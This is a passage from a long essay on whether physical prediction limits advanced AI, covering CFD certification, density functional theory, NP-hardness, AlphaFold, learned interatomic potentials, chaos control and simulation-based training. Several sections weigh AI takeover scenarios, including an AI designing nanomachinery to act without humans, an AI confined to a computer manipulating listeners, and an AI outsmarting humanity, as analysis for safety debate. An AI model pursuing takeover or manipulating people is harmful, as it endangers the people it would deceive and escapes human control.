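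The computing needed to build a network includes the simulations that produce its training data. Ashton and colleagues' 500 runs each took 40 hours on 1,536 cores, or about 30 million core-hours in total. Volkswagen had already run its simulations for other reasons, so its training data required almost no extra computing. A company that starts from nothing will make up for the computing time only if it tests a great many similar designs.

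### The physical tests that remain

Regulators have been slower than designers to accept simulation. In a 2008 presentation, Ball said that certification was done "by demonstration" but would be done by simulation in the future, and asked when that would happen. In 2016, Spalart and Venkatakrishnan reported efforts to use CFD in certifying specific cases, such as small changes to an existing aircraft. The hope was to avoid some flight tests, partly because they are expensive and can be dangerous. This "certification by analysis" still relied on ground tests and comparisons with earlier aircraft as well as on CFD.

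A manufacturer that wants to replace a test with a simulation has to show how large the simulation's error might be, and the authority can compare that error with the noise in flight measurements. Showing this is harder than producing one accurate result. Wind tunnels have errors too, but their methods have changed little, so engineers know from long experience how tunnel results differ from flight. CFD programs change from year to year, and each change makes some of the engineers' experience with them out of date.

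Physical tests can also cover things that an aerodynamic simulation leaves out. Virgin's car needed no wind tunnel, but it still had to pass Formula 1's crash tests, as Pitpass' *Wirth Research breaks new ground in design of Virgin F1 car* (2009) notes. For less critical parts, a manufacturer can sometimes go straight from the computer to the finished product. Boeing used CFD to design small fins for the nose of the 737, to quieten the air at the base of the windscreen. It ran no aerodynamic tests on the fins, and then measured the noise at the pilot's ear in flight.

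## Computing molecules and materials from known laws

Chemists know the law that governs molecules and solids at least as well as engineers know the equations of air flow. It is the Schrödinger equation, published in 1926, and in principle one could use it to calculate how strongly atoms bind, what colour a crystal has and whether it conducts electricity. In practice, the computation grows far too fast with the number of electrons. This is the main obstacle, rather than chaos, because the usual task is to find a state that doesn't change. Useful predictions therefore depend on how accurate an approximation can be while still being practical to compute.

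### Why exact calculation is out of reach

For atoms whose nuclei stay in place, the equation is HΨ = EΨ, with

H = −½ Σ_i ∇_i² − Σ_i Σ_A Z_A/|r_i − R_A| + Σ_{i<j} 1/|r_i − r_j|.

Ψ is the wavefunction, which describes all the electrons together, and E is their energy. Electron i is at r_i, and nucleus A, with charge Z_A, is at R_A. The physical constants equal 1 in these units. The terms of H represent the electrons' energy of motion, their attraction to the nuclei and their repulsion from one another.

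Without the repulsion, you could describe each electron separately. If you divide space into 10 points in each direction, or 1,000 in all, one electron takes 1,000 numbers and 28 electrons take 28,000. But repulsion makes the likely position of each electron depend on where all the others are, so the wavefunction needs a number for every combination of positions. For the 28 electrons of one sodium and one chlorine atom, the repeating unit of table salt, that is

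(10³)^28 = 10^84

numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A computer with a thousand times as much memory could handle one more electron.

### What density functional theory approximates

Most calculations therefore use density functional theory (DFT), which is a coarse description of the electrons. It replaces the wavefunction with the density n(r), the average number of electrons per unit of volume at each point. On the same grid that takes 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density is enough to determine the lowest energy. Kohn and Lu Sham wrote that energy a year later as

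E[n] = T_s[n] + ∫ v(r) n(r) d³r + ½ ∬ n(r) n(r′)/|r − r′| d³r d³r′ + E_xc[n].

T_s is the kinetic energy that electrons with this density would have if they didn't repel each other, v is the attraction of the nuclei, and the double integral is the repulsion of the density from itself. Everything else about how the electrons affect one another goes into E_xc. The proof shows that E_xc depends only on the density but gives no practical way to compute it. The simplest common approximation, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons near each point as part of a uniform gas of the same density.

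How well this works depends on the quantity being computed. A band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, and its width determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. LDA often underestimates it by a factor of two or more. The GW method treats the interaction between electrons more carefully and is much more accurate, but its computing time grows as the fourth power of the number of electrons, while LDA's grows as the cube. The table assumes that a 128-core machine needs one minute for LDA with 100 valence electrons (the outer ones, which form bonds), and that the two methods differ only in how they scale. A hundred valence electrons is typical of an oxide crystal with about ten atoms in its repeating unit.

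| Valence electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The computing time for LDA and GW doesn't grow exponentially with the number of electrons, but it soon becomes prohibitive. In the same time, a machine ten times as fast could handle 2.2 times as many electrons with LDA and 1.8 times as many with GW.

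Even GW isn't exact. In a 2006 comparison by van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev, a fast version missed some band gaps by 20 percent or more. The full version was sometimes almost exactly right, but it was off by 7 percent for calcium oxide, 8 percent for diamond and 11 percent for zinc oxide. An 8 percent error is enough to predict green light from a blue LED, since a gap of 2.6 electronvolts gives light of 477 nanometres and a gap of 2.4 gives 517. Neither method can guarantee 1 percent accuracy for an arbitrary material.

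These calculations also describe an ideal crystal. The band gap of a particular block of silicon depends on its impurities, temperature and pressure, so predicting it requires measurements of these as well as computing power.

Materials scientists mostly use such calculations to narrow a search. A fast method, which only has to be roughly right, rejects perhaps 90 percent of several thousand candidates. A slower method rejects most of the rest, and a laboratory makes the few that remain.

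A sceptic can argue from this that even an AI much better than today's physicists would need experiments. Its computing power would be finite, so it would have to approximate, and an invention that relies on one approximation after another is unlikely to work the first time. Each experiment takes time, can go wrong and gives other people a chance to notice what the AI is doing. The band gap is good evidence that approximation is unavoidable, but it shows only how accurate existing methods are. More generally, Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that an efficient exact method for E_xc, valid for every system, would solve problems that most computer scientists consider intractable. An AI could still find a method that is nearly right for the materials people want.

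### The argument from NP-hardness

Some people think complexity theory sets a general limit on AI. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The usual example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 possible tours. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. NP-hardness is a more severe obstacle than P-completeness, the property proved for rule 110, because P-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time.

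In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern sets out the argument that computational complexity limits AI, drawing partly on posts by the writer Ramez Naam. In this argument, most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse, so any agent can solve only small cases of them. The best agent will solve only slightly larger cases than the others, gain slightly more from it, and make little difference in the long run. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers every premise questionable or false.

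His objection to the first premise is that a proof of NP-hardness applies to methods that must work in every case, including the worst. Typical cases can be much easier, and programs have solved the traveling salesman problem for as many as 85,900 cities. Physical prediction benefits from this only if the cases that occur in nature are among the easy ones. The proof doesn't show whether they are, so that has to be investigated separately.

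Many users also don't need the exact answer. By 2007 there was a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible one, and hardly any delivery company would pay to shorten it further. Its makers could prove that limit without knowing the shortest tour, but a calculated band gap comes with no such guarantee. Researchers had to measure diamond's band gap to learn that the calculated figure was 8 percent off.

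Gwern adds that faster programs and more hardware help even when the scaling stays the same. How much they help depends on the scaling. A thousandfold increase in computing power lets LDA handle ten times as many electrons, but it lets the exact calculation handle only one more.

He thinks it matters more in practice that people can change the problem. A warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow barcodes on the floor, and spies who can't break a code look for a mistake in the software that uses it. This is his strongest point for design, because an engineer who needs a stiff, light alloy can restrict the search to alloys whose properties the calculations get right. But someone predicting how an existing pipeline will corrode doesn't have that choice.

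Gwern disputes the later premises, arguing that small advantages can have large effects when they add up. Using chess ratings, he calculates that the program Komodo would have scored about 94 percent per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and would therefore have won 99.8 percent of five-game matches. This example is about competition, and adding up small advantages will not correct the calculated band gap of diamond. But the argument does apply to a search for materials. If a better model raises the share of candidates that work from 5 to 10 percent, the laboratory has to make half as many for each success and can use the time saved on the next search.

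*10 quick takes about AGI* goes further than Gwern in claiming that complexity theory is of no practical use for understanding the limits of AI. But ordinary encryption relies on problems that seem to be hard in typical cases, not only in the worst ones, and it works in practice when the software has no mistakes. lazygraduatestudent, a commenter who studies complexity theory, accepts Gwern's points about typical cases and faster programs but replies that many problems are hard both in theory and in practice. The commenter thinks predicting chaotic systems very well may be one of them, and adds that this would not make AI safe.

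### Protein structure as a test

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Naam gave protein folding as an example of a problem that would hold AI back. A 1998 proof by Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton supported him. It showed that folding is NP-hard in a simplified model, in which the chain is a string of beads on a cubic grid. Some beads repel water, and the task is to find the shape that puts as many of these as possible next to each other. A chain of 100 beads has more than 10^60 possible shapes.

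In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratories measure them. This is consistent with the proof, which covers every possible sequence of beads, because natural proteins are a tiny and unusual selection. A cell needs its proteins to fold quickly and into the same shape each time, so evolution has tended to remove sequences that get stuck. If a sequence were as hard as the worst case in the proof, the protein itself would probably not reach its best shape either.

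AlphaFold also doesn't search through the possible shapes. It learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and it compares a protein's sequence with related ones from other species. When two places in the chain tend to mutate together, they are often in contact in the folded protein. AlphaFold could therefore predict structures without doing the exact calculation, which would have been impossible, but it would not have worked without the laboratory measurements.

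Its successes are concentrated where those measurements and related sequences are plentiful. *Contra EY*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that AlphaFold 2 gives one stable shape per protein, although many proteins change shape, for example with acidity. AlphaFold 2 also leaves out metals and other small molecules that a protein holds. AlphaFold 3 added small molecules in 2024, but two studies from 2025 suggest that it relies heavily on resemblance to known cases. Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill altered the pocket in which a protein holds ATP, a molecule that cells use for energy, so that ATP should no longer fit. AlphaFold 3 and similar networks generally still placed it there. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues found that such predictions became less accurate as the pairs of protein and molecule became less similar to those in the training data. Designers of new proteins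 work with these less familiar cases.

### How accurate learned forces are

For materials, researchers have trained networks to replace DFT itself. A learned interatomic potential treats the total energy as a sum over the atoms,

E = Σ_i E_i,

and computes each E_i from the types and positions of the atoms around atom i. The force on an atom is then −∂E/∂r_i, the rate at which the energy falls as the atom moves. Because each atom interacts only with those nearby, the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms.

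*FACTO* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of such models from ByteDance. The fastest computes the forces on 1,000 silicon atoms about 150 times a second. These atoms have 4,000 valence electrons, so a single LDA calculation would take about 44 days on the scaling in the table. The hardware differs, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap.

The largest independent accuracy test comes from Hart and Pursley (2026), in *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* They used 14 models to calculate the formation energies of about 1.45 million ordered structures, mostly alloys of two or three metals, and compared the results with AFLOW, a DFT database that none of the models had trained on. Formation energy is a compound's energy relative to that of its pure elements, and it helps determine whether the compound is stable. The best model, eqV2, had a mean error of 18.3 meV (thousandths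 of an electronvolt) per atom. The next best had 25.5, and an older one, CHGNet, had 127. These averages leave out the few structures with errors above 1,000 meV per atom. For comparison, the typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 26 meV.

Hart and Pursley also compared DFT databases with one another. On a typical structure, AFLOW and two other databases differed by 6 to 8 meV per atom, but a minority of large disagreements raised the average to between 16 and 30. The best models are about as close to AFLOW as another DFT database is, so ranking them by differences smaller than those between databases means little. Part of eqV2's lead also came from the test procedure. Each model had to let the atoms settle before computing the energy, and eqV2 hardly moved them from AFLOW's positions, while the other models moved them further. When all the models used the same atomic positions,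 eqV2's lead shrank from 7 meV to 0.4.

As with the CFD surrogates, these figures don't include any error in the reference method. Matbench Discovery, a public ranking of such models, also uses DFT results as its ground truth, according to *Training a Foundation Model for Materials on a Budget* (2025).

A good score on atoms at rest also doesn't guarantee realistic motion. Each predicted force affects where the atoms go next, so small errors can accumulate. When Liu and colleagues compared 46 models on Matbench Discovery, the one with the best combined score for crystal stability and heat conduction came 43rd for simulated motion. Another test simulates 128 hydrogen molecules burning with 64 oxygen molecules over two million steps. Two older models broke down about a quarter of the way through, and a third finished without producing any water. The four versions of FACTO produced 86 to 90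 percent of the maximum possible amount of water. ByteDance ran the FACTO tests itself, so these results need an outside check.

### Computed materials in the laboratory

A better test of a computed material is to make it. Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in 2023 that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 computed compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the products a year later and concluded that none was a new material. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions at random. The calculations assumed that each element occupies its own positions, and the laboratory's automatic analysis did not detect the difference.

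Disorder of this kind also appeared in a smaller test. In 2025, Claudio Zeni and colleagues at Microsoft published MatterGen, a network that proposes crystals with a requested property. They requested a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. Their partners made one of the proposed crystals, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and measured 169 gigapascals, about 15 percent less. The tantalum and chromium atoms were partly mixed up in the real crystal. We can't estimate a success rate from one success, but an error of 15 percent is small enough for the calculation to be useful in a search.

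So even if the computed energy of the proposed crystal is correct, the chemist can end up with a different crystal. DFT can treat disorder, but only by computing many arrangements of the atoms, and a search through thousands of candidates usually omits that step.

### Whether an AI could skip trial and error

*Contra EY* and the comments under it contain a long dispute about what this means for AI. The post objects to Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI designs new molecular machinery mostly by calculation and the machinery works almost at once. It argues that new technologies take decades of trial and error. The Wright brothers took four years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. The first mass-produced mRNA vaccine came 36 years after the first synthesis. According to the post, an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human hands.

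One commenter answers that such intervals include long periods when few people worked on the problem or when it had to wait for better materials. An AI would also start with the physics and experimental results people have already collected. These are good reasons not to use the 30 years as an estimate, but they don't show that an AI would need no experiments.

The commenter anonymousaisafety, whom the post quotes, argues that to skip experiments altogether, an AI would have to simulate physical systems both perfectly and efficiently. Electrical engineers don't do that even for circuits, where they know the laws well. They use quick simulations while designing and run a slow, detailed one on the most critical part before paying for manufacture, but the finished board still sometimes fails.

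Others reply that an AI wouldn't need to predict everything, because it could avoid the hard cases and keep backups. Suppose a design has 20 parts and the AI has a 94 percent chance of being right about each. The chance that all 20 work is only 0.94^20, or 29 percent. If every part has a backup that fails independently, the chance that both fail is 0.36 percent, and the whole design works 93 percent of the time. But the failures may well not be independent. If the AI computed a part and its backup with the same approximation to E_xc, an error in that approximation could make both fail.

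One proposal is to choose designs that are easy to simulate. If the energy needed to break a bond varies by 5 percent for complicated reasons, a designer can supply 10 percent more than the usual amount and ignore the reasons, just as bridge builders use safety margins. An opponent replies that people can't predict the outcome of even fairly simple reactions and that nobody can build a machine out of parts they don't understand. A commenter who simulates materials professionally says that exact simulation is impossibly slow, but that approximations at different levels work quite well for different purposes.

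A margin works only if the designer knows how large the error can be, so someone must already have measured enough bonds to know that the variation is 5 percent and not 50. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that an experienced engineer's new circuit board often works the first time because manufacturers have studied every chip on it and specified how it behaves. Molecular-scale machines, the post argues, have no such stock of well-understood parts. Success at the first attempt therefore usually depends on earlier experiments. An AI could benefit from those as much as people do, but only for designs close to what people have already tested.

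The remaining disagreement is about how many new experiments an AI would need and how long each would take. Better models can reduce the number by rejecting more bad candidates in advance. The duration varies greatly. The A-Lab tried 58 compounds in 17 days, so the work need not take decades, at least for powders that form in an oven from known ingredients. A complex chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to go from raw material to finished product, according to anonymousaisafety. Ten successive rounds of prototypes at 14 weeks each would take nearly three years, even if the designer needed no time to think between them.

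## Steering a system that cannot be forecast far ahead

An engineer can start from an inaccurate calculation, build a prototype, measure what went wrong and alter the next one. A feedback controller works the same way on a running system, measuring it repeatedly and correcting small deviations before they grow. This works even on some chaotic systems, and the controller only has to predict as far ahead as its next correction.

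### Holding a chaotic system in place

In *Controlling Chaos* (1990), Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed how to steer a chaotic system with very small corrections. A chaotic system never settles into a repeating pattern, but infinitely many such patterns exist within its range of behaviour. They are all unstable, so the system comes close to one, follows it for a while and then drifts away. The method has four steps.

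1. Record the system's behaviour, find some of these patterns and choose the most useful one.
2. Estimate how fast errors grow near that pattern, and how the pattern shifts when you slightly change something adjustable, such as a voltage.
3. Wait until the system comes close to the pattern by itself.
4. From then on, measure it at every step and change the voltage by just enough to cancel the error expected at the next step.

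The logistic map, a standard example of chaos, shows the arithmetic:

x_{n+1} = r x_n (1 − x_n).

Here x can stand for an insect population, as a share of the most its habitat could hold, and r for how fast the insects breed. At r = 3.9, the value that *Almost Periodicity in Chaos* (2017) uses for the same method, the population varies chaotically from year to year. But if x were exactly 1 − 1/3.9, or about 0.744, it would stay there for ever. Suppose x is off from this fixed point by a small error e_n, and someone changes r by a small amount Δr_n for one year. The next error is then about

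e_{n+1} ≈ −1.9 e_n + 0.19 Δr_n.

The first coefficient is the slope of the map at the fixed point, r(1 − 2x), and the second is x(1 − x). Without control, the error grows 1.9-fold and changes sign each year. If x starts just 0.001 too high, it will be 0.39 nine years later, so a forecast of 0.744 will be useless.

Setting e_{n+1} to zero gives the change in r that cancels the error, Δr_n ≈ 10 e_n. If the error is 0.001, raising r from 3.90 to 3.91 for one year reduces it to less than 0.00001.

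If each measurement of x is wrong by up to 0.0001, a forecast from a single measurement fails after about 13 years. But someone who measures x and adjusts r every year can keep x within about 0.0002 of the fixed point indefinitely, because each adjustment leaves only the effect of the latest measurement error. They need only three numbers, which they can estimate from past data without knowing the equation: the position of the fixed point, the growth rate of errors there and the effect of changing r.

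A controller limited to smaller corrections has to wait longer before it can act. If r can change by at most 0.01, the controller can act only when x is within 0.001 of the fixed point, which happens roughly once in 500 years. *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) shows that for maps like this one, halving the largest allowed change doubles the average wait.

Experimenters have used the method on a vibrating magnetic ribbon, a diode circuit, a laser, a loop of heated fluid and a chemical reaction, according to *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015). Ott and colleagues point out that chaos can be an advantage. In a system that repeats itself stably, a small change alters the pattern only slightly, whereas a chaotic system offers many patterns to choose from. But the method can hold only patterns that already exist in the system. In 2000, Boccaletti and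 colleagues still called the control of systems spread out in space, such as turbulent flows, an open question. So success with a ribbon or a laser doesn't show that the method could control the weather.

### What feedback requires

Feedback works only if measurements are frequent, responses are fast enough, the available actions are strong enough, and the system stays within the range where those actions can still correct it. The table shows what happens to the insects when one of these conditions is not met.

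| Missing requirement | Result in the logistic map |
|---|---|
| Frequent measurement | With one reading every ten years, an error of 0.001 carries x far from the fixed point before the next reading. |
| Fast response | If each correction takes effect a year late, it pushes x the wrong way, and errors grow 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.9-fold. |
| Strong enough action | If r can change by at most 0.01, an error of more than about 0.002 grows faster than the controller can reduce it. |
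| A system within reach | If r rises above 4, x can exceed 1. The formula then gives ever larger negative numbers, so x never returns. |

A controller can make up for a delay by forecasting what the error will be when its correction takes effect. How far ahead it must forecast therefore depends on the length of the delay, and hardly at all on how long it has to keep control. With a delay of about ten years, controlling the insects would be nearly as hard as forecasting them. Delay also prevents anyone on Earth from steering a landing on Mars. The descent takes about seven minutes, while a radio signal takes between three and 22 minutes to reach Earth, so the spacecraft has to measure and correct its own course.

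Random disturbances can also interrupt control. Ott and colleagues tested this on a chaotic map with two variables. The system stayed near the chosen pattern most of the time, but occasionally a disturbance pushed it away, and it moved chaotically until it came close again. This happened less often when there was less noise. Such an interruption could destroy an aeroplane, though a laser can tolerate it.

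Without repeated measurement, even a clever first push gives little lasting control over a chaotic system. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a familiar story in which an AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in a later conversation, starting a chain of events that no human could understand. To plan this, the AI would have to forecast the whole chain from its first sentence. It would be much easier to influence a few people repeatedly and see how each responded.

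One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post calls chaotic systems "steerable systems", since a weak influence can move them a long way. Another agrees that they can be steered, but "only with ongoing intervention". The logistic map supports both points. Changing r by a quarter of one percent is enough to hold the population steady, but if the controller stops measuring, it loses control within about a decade.

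### What a planner's model can leave out

The insects' controller needs just three numbers because it has only one goal. An agent that chooses among many actions usually needs a larger model. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) shows that even this larger model can be wrong about most things. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for what its actions achieve.

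Suppose a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, takes the agent from state s to a next state S′ and earns it a reward R on the way. If v gives the value of being in each state, the expected value of following π for one step is

T_π v(s) = E[R + γ v(S′)],

where E is the average over everything that might happen and γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same T_π v for every combination of the two, in every state. A planner that uses only those policies and value functions will then make the same plans with either model.

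For example, suppose a driver can choose between a motorway that takes 40 minutes in dry weather and a back road that always takes 45. The chance of rain is 30 percent, but her model's estimate is 90. If rain doesn't slow the motorway down, this error has no effect. If rain adds ten minutes, the motorway takes 43 minutes on average, but her model predicts 49, so she wrongly takes the back road. If rain adds only two minutes, the model's average is slightly wrong, but she still makes the right choice. A planner can therefore choose correctly with a model that falls short of value equivalence.

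The more purposes a model must serve, the fewer ways it can be wrong. In an environment with 100 states and four possible actions in each, a full model consists of 39,600 independent probabilities. Planning with three value functions and four sufficiently different policies places only 1,200 conditions on those probabilities, so a model can be wrong in a great many ways and still work perfectly for that planning. With 100 independent value functions, only the true model meets all the conditions.

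Grimm and colleagues also prove that a model trained to match the environment as closely as possible can miss a value-equivalent solution even when one is available. A network too small to learn everything may use its capacity on details that don't affect any decision. They argue that their principle explains the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go without being given the rules. Its internal model predicts the rewards, good moves and likely winner without being trained to reproduce the board.

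### What a capable agent must have learned

An agent that can achieve enough different goals must learn a predictive model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove this in *General agents contain world models* for a simple kind of environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent counts as capable if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

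The proof shows how to recover the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with a probability of 0.3. Tell the robot that it can succeed in either of two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or it can press a blue button and have the door open more than k times. If k is 10, a capable robot presses blue. If k is 50, it presses red. It switches near k = 30, and from this you can estimate the probability, even if nobody designed the robot to contain a model of doors. The estimate P̂ satisfies

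|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an agent with δ = 0.1 that can handle 101 sub-goals, the error in the estimated probability of an event is at most 0.075 if the true probability is one half. Halving this bound requires the agent to handle about four times as many sub-goals. If the true probability is one in a thousand, the bound is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so a capable agent could satisfy the theorem and still know almost nothing about rare accidents.

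The theorem also assumes that the environment's probabilities never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other, sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions, though the model recovered from a randomising agent is less accurate. The assumption that the agent can always get back to an earlier state is harder to defend outside a computer, because some mistakes can't be undone.

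Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent judged only on the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any of the probabilities. The theorem doesn't apply to narrow controllers either. The insects' controller can hold x at 0.744, but nobody could learn from its actions how the population changes near 0.2.

Richens and colleagues say that the "good regulator" theorem of 1970 shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller doesn't act at random. A device that always does the same thing would meet that condition. They reject the common reading of the theorem, that every good controller contains a model of what it controls.

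They conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, which supports sceptics about AI. Where learning such a model isn't feasible, there is no guarantee that the agent will succeed at long tasks it hasn't practised. It will have to learn as it goes, only as fast as the world responds.

This limit is real, but it doesn't require perfect simulation. The model in the theorem gives the probabilities for one step ahead, so it can be accurate for a system that nobody can forecast a hundred steps ahead. The theorem also compares the agent with the best possible agent, so if chaos limits even the best agent to a 40 percent chance of success, an agent that succeeds 36 percent of the time still counts as capable with δ = 0.1.

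### Practising in simulation

A robot can practise a skill far more times in a simulator than in a laboratory, but the practice is useful only if the skill also works in the real world. The simulator's friction, weights and delays will be slightly wrong, so engineers often vary them at random during training, a method called domain randomisation. If a real floor's friction is between 0.4 and 0.8 and the robot has learned to walk at every value in that range, engineers don't need to know the exact figure. But the method doesn't protect against differences between the simulator and the real world that nobody thought to vary. It can also make the robot move more cautiously than it needs to, since one way of walking has to suit every floor.

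The best-known early success was OpenAI's robot hand of 2019, which learned in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn. The simulator varied properties such as the cube's size and the friction of the fingers, over ranges that widened as the hand improved. Training took the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. The hand's network had a memory, so it could adjust to the real cube during the first few moves. The hand completed the hardest test in only two of ten attempts, but the task involved many changing points of contact, which are hard to simulate accurately.

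Researchers have since trained networks to act as the simulator. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" covers many things, from models that predict the next state to video generators, and that a model need only capture properties relevant to its purpose. In 2025, Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta presented V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It predicts a compressed description of the next image, so it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. A robot arm used it to compare possible movements and made the best one. The arm then took a new image and planned again, so the model's errors had little time to grow. In laboratories that were not in the training data, the arm picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in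 65 to 80 percent of attempts.

Longer tasks are harder. Also in 2025, Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap trained an agent, Dreamer 4, to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent learned a model of the game from recordings of people playing and then practised only inside that model. In the real game, it found a diamond in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. Earlier agents trained only on recordings had done worse, but Dreamer 4 was still far from reliable, even though Minecraft runs on a known program.

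In February 2026 the driverless-car company Waymo announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates scenes a user can move through. Waymo said the simulator could produce situations its cars had almost never encountered, such as a tornado. The announcement didn't settle whether a generated tornado behaves enough like a real one to teach a car anything useful.

### Lee's objection to simulation

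In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that practice in simulation can't take an AI far beyond human ability at most real tasks. He was answering a reader, Isaac King, who had compared the world to chess. Programs such as AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against themselves, and King argued that the world also follows fairly simple rules, the laws of physics, so an AI could practise in a simulation of them.

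Lee accepts this for simple mechanical tasks like the Rubik's cube. But simulated driving, unlike simulated chess, is a different and probably easier problem than the real thing. By 2021, Waymo's software had driven 20 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on real roads. It crashed less often than people did, but still had trouble with unusual traffic and with directions from police officers. Lee says that simulating an officer properly would require simulating a brain.

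Lee's rocket example doesn't depend on people. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so somebody has to decide what to leave out, and that requires knowing how rockets fail. For example, fuel that sloshes in its tank can push a rocket off course. Lee argues that an engineer who knows enough to include this in the simulator probably knows enough to avoid it in the rocket. Neither the simulator nor the rocket's design will account for failures that nobody has thought of.

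This last step is too strong. Sloshing follows from the equations of fluid flow, so an engineer who never considered it can still discover it in a simulation, but only if the simulator treats the fuel as a liquid rather than a solid weight. Engineers can therefore use simulation to find failures they didn't foresee, as long as those failures arise from things the simulator includes. Simulators usually don't model missing parts, wrong materials or skipped checks.

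Lee's strongest claim is that real data must come first. Waymo needed its real miles to find out whether its simulator was accurate. Learned world models also need real data. V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video, and Dreamer 4 on recordings of people playing Minecraft. But these models change what kind of data an AI needs. Only a tiny part of V-JEPA 2's training data came from robots, and most of the rest already existed. For a task like launching a new kind of rocket, there is no such existing data, and somebody has to launch rockets to collect it.

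Some of the evidence in the essay is out of date. Lee mentions that Waymo did not yet offer driverless rides on freeways, but it began offering them in November 2025. This weakens any suggestion that such gaps are permanent. It is little evidence that simulation closed this one, because the cars had also driven many more real miles by then.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) makes a related argument about AIs that rewrite their own programs. He uses a model of an agent that reasons by the rules of probability to show that it can improve its predictions only to a limited extent by self-modification alone. An AI that can also buy sensors, run experiments or read other people's measurements isn't confined to the data it started with, but all of these take time or money, as Lee also argues.

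### Chaos and the advantage over rivals

The post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues against the view that chaos would stop an AI from outsmarting humanity. It objects that if planning needs prediction and chaos prevents prediction, then people couldn't plan either, yet they do. This refutes any claim that chaos makes effective planning impossible, but not Heninger and Johnson's weaker claim that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in chaotic systems.

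The post then raises a better question, whether people have already found nearly all the regularity there is. It argues that this would be very hard to show, because any argument for it would have to allow for the further progress people themselves expect to make. That is a fair point about the burden of proof, but the post doesn't estimate how much regularity remains, and we can't conclude that a lot remains just because there is little evidence against it.

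A planner can also make a chaotic system predictable by changing it. The post's example is a double pendulum, which fast vibration can hold upright. The arithmetic is simpler for a single pendulum. If its pivot moves up and down a distance a each way at an angular frequency ω, the upright position becomes stable when (aω)² is greater than 2gL, where L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A pendulum 20 centimetres long needs about 32 vibrations a second if the pivot moves one centimetre each way. This method requires no measurements or forecasts, but it does need a motor attached to the pivot, and nobody has an equivalent for the atmosphere.

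A planner can also avoid the chaotic part, as good pinball players do when they catch the ball. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post says that a well-designed AI would make plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". Many goals allow this. A company that can't forecast next month's wind can still keep the lights on with batteries and a gas plant, at a cost. It wouldn't have that option if it had promised to run the town on wind power alone, however intelligent its planners were. Heninger and Johnson are right that a sceptic who says an AI can't reach a goal would have to rule out every way around the chaotic part. Anyone who says an AI could reach a particular goal likewise has to show that at least one way around it exists.

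The post's claim that an AI could take over despite these limits also depends on the unstated assumption that the AI only has to do better than its opponents. A slightly better forecast is enough in some contests, such as speculation, but a farmer whose forecast is slightly better than his neighbour's will still lose his crop to the same hailstorm.

A forecasting advantage is less useful against an opponent who uses feedback. Suppose one player nudges the insect population by 0.001 and relies on chaos to amplify the change, while the other measures the population every year and can change r by 0.01. The second player cancels the nudge within a year, knowing only three numbers about the map. Another commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post argues more generally that controllers with "tighter feedback loops" can compensate for a cleverer opponent's interference, unless the interference disables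 them. They can also base some decisions on random numbers, which even a far more intelligent opponent can't predict.

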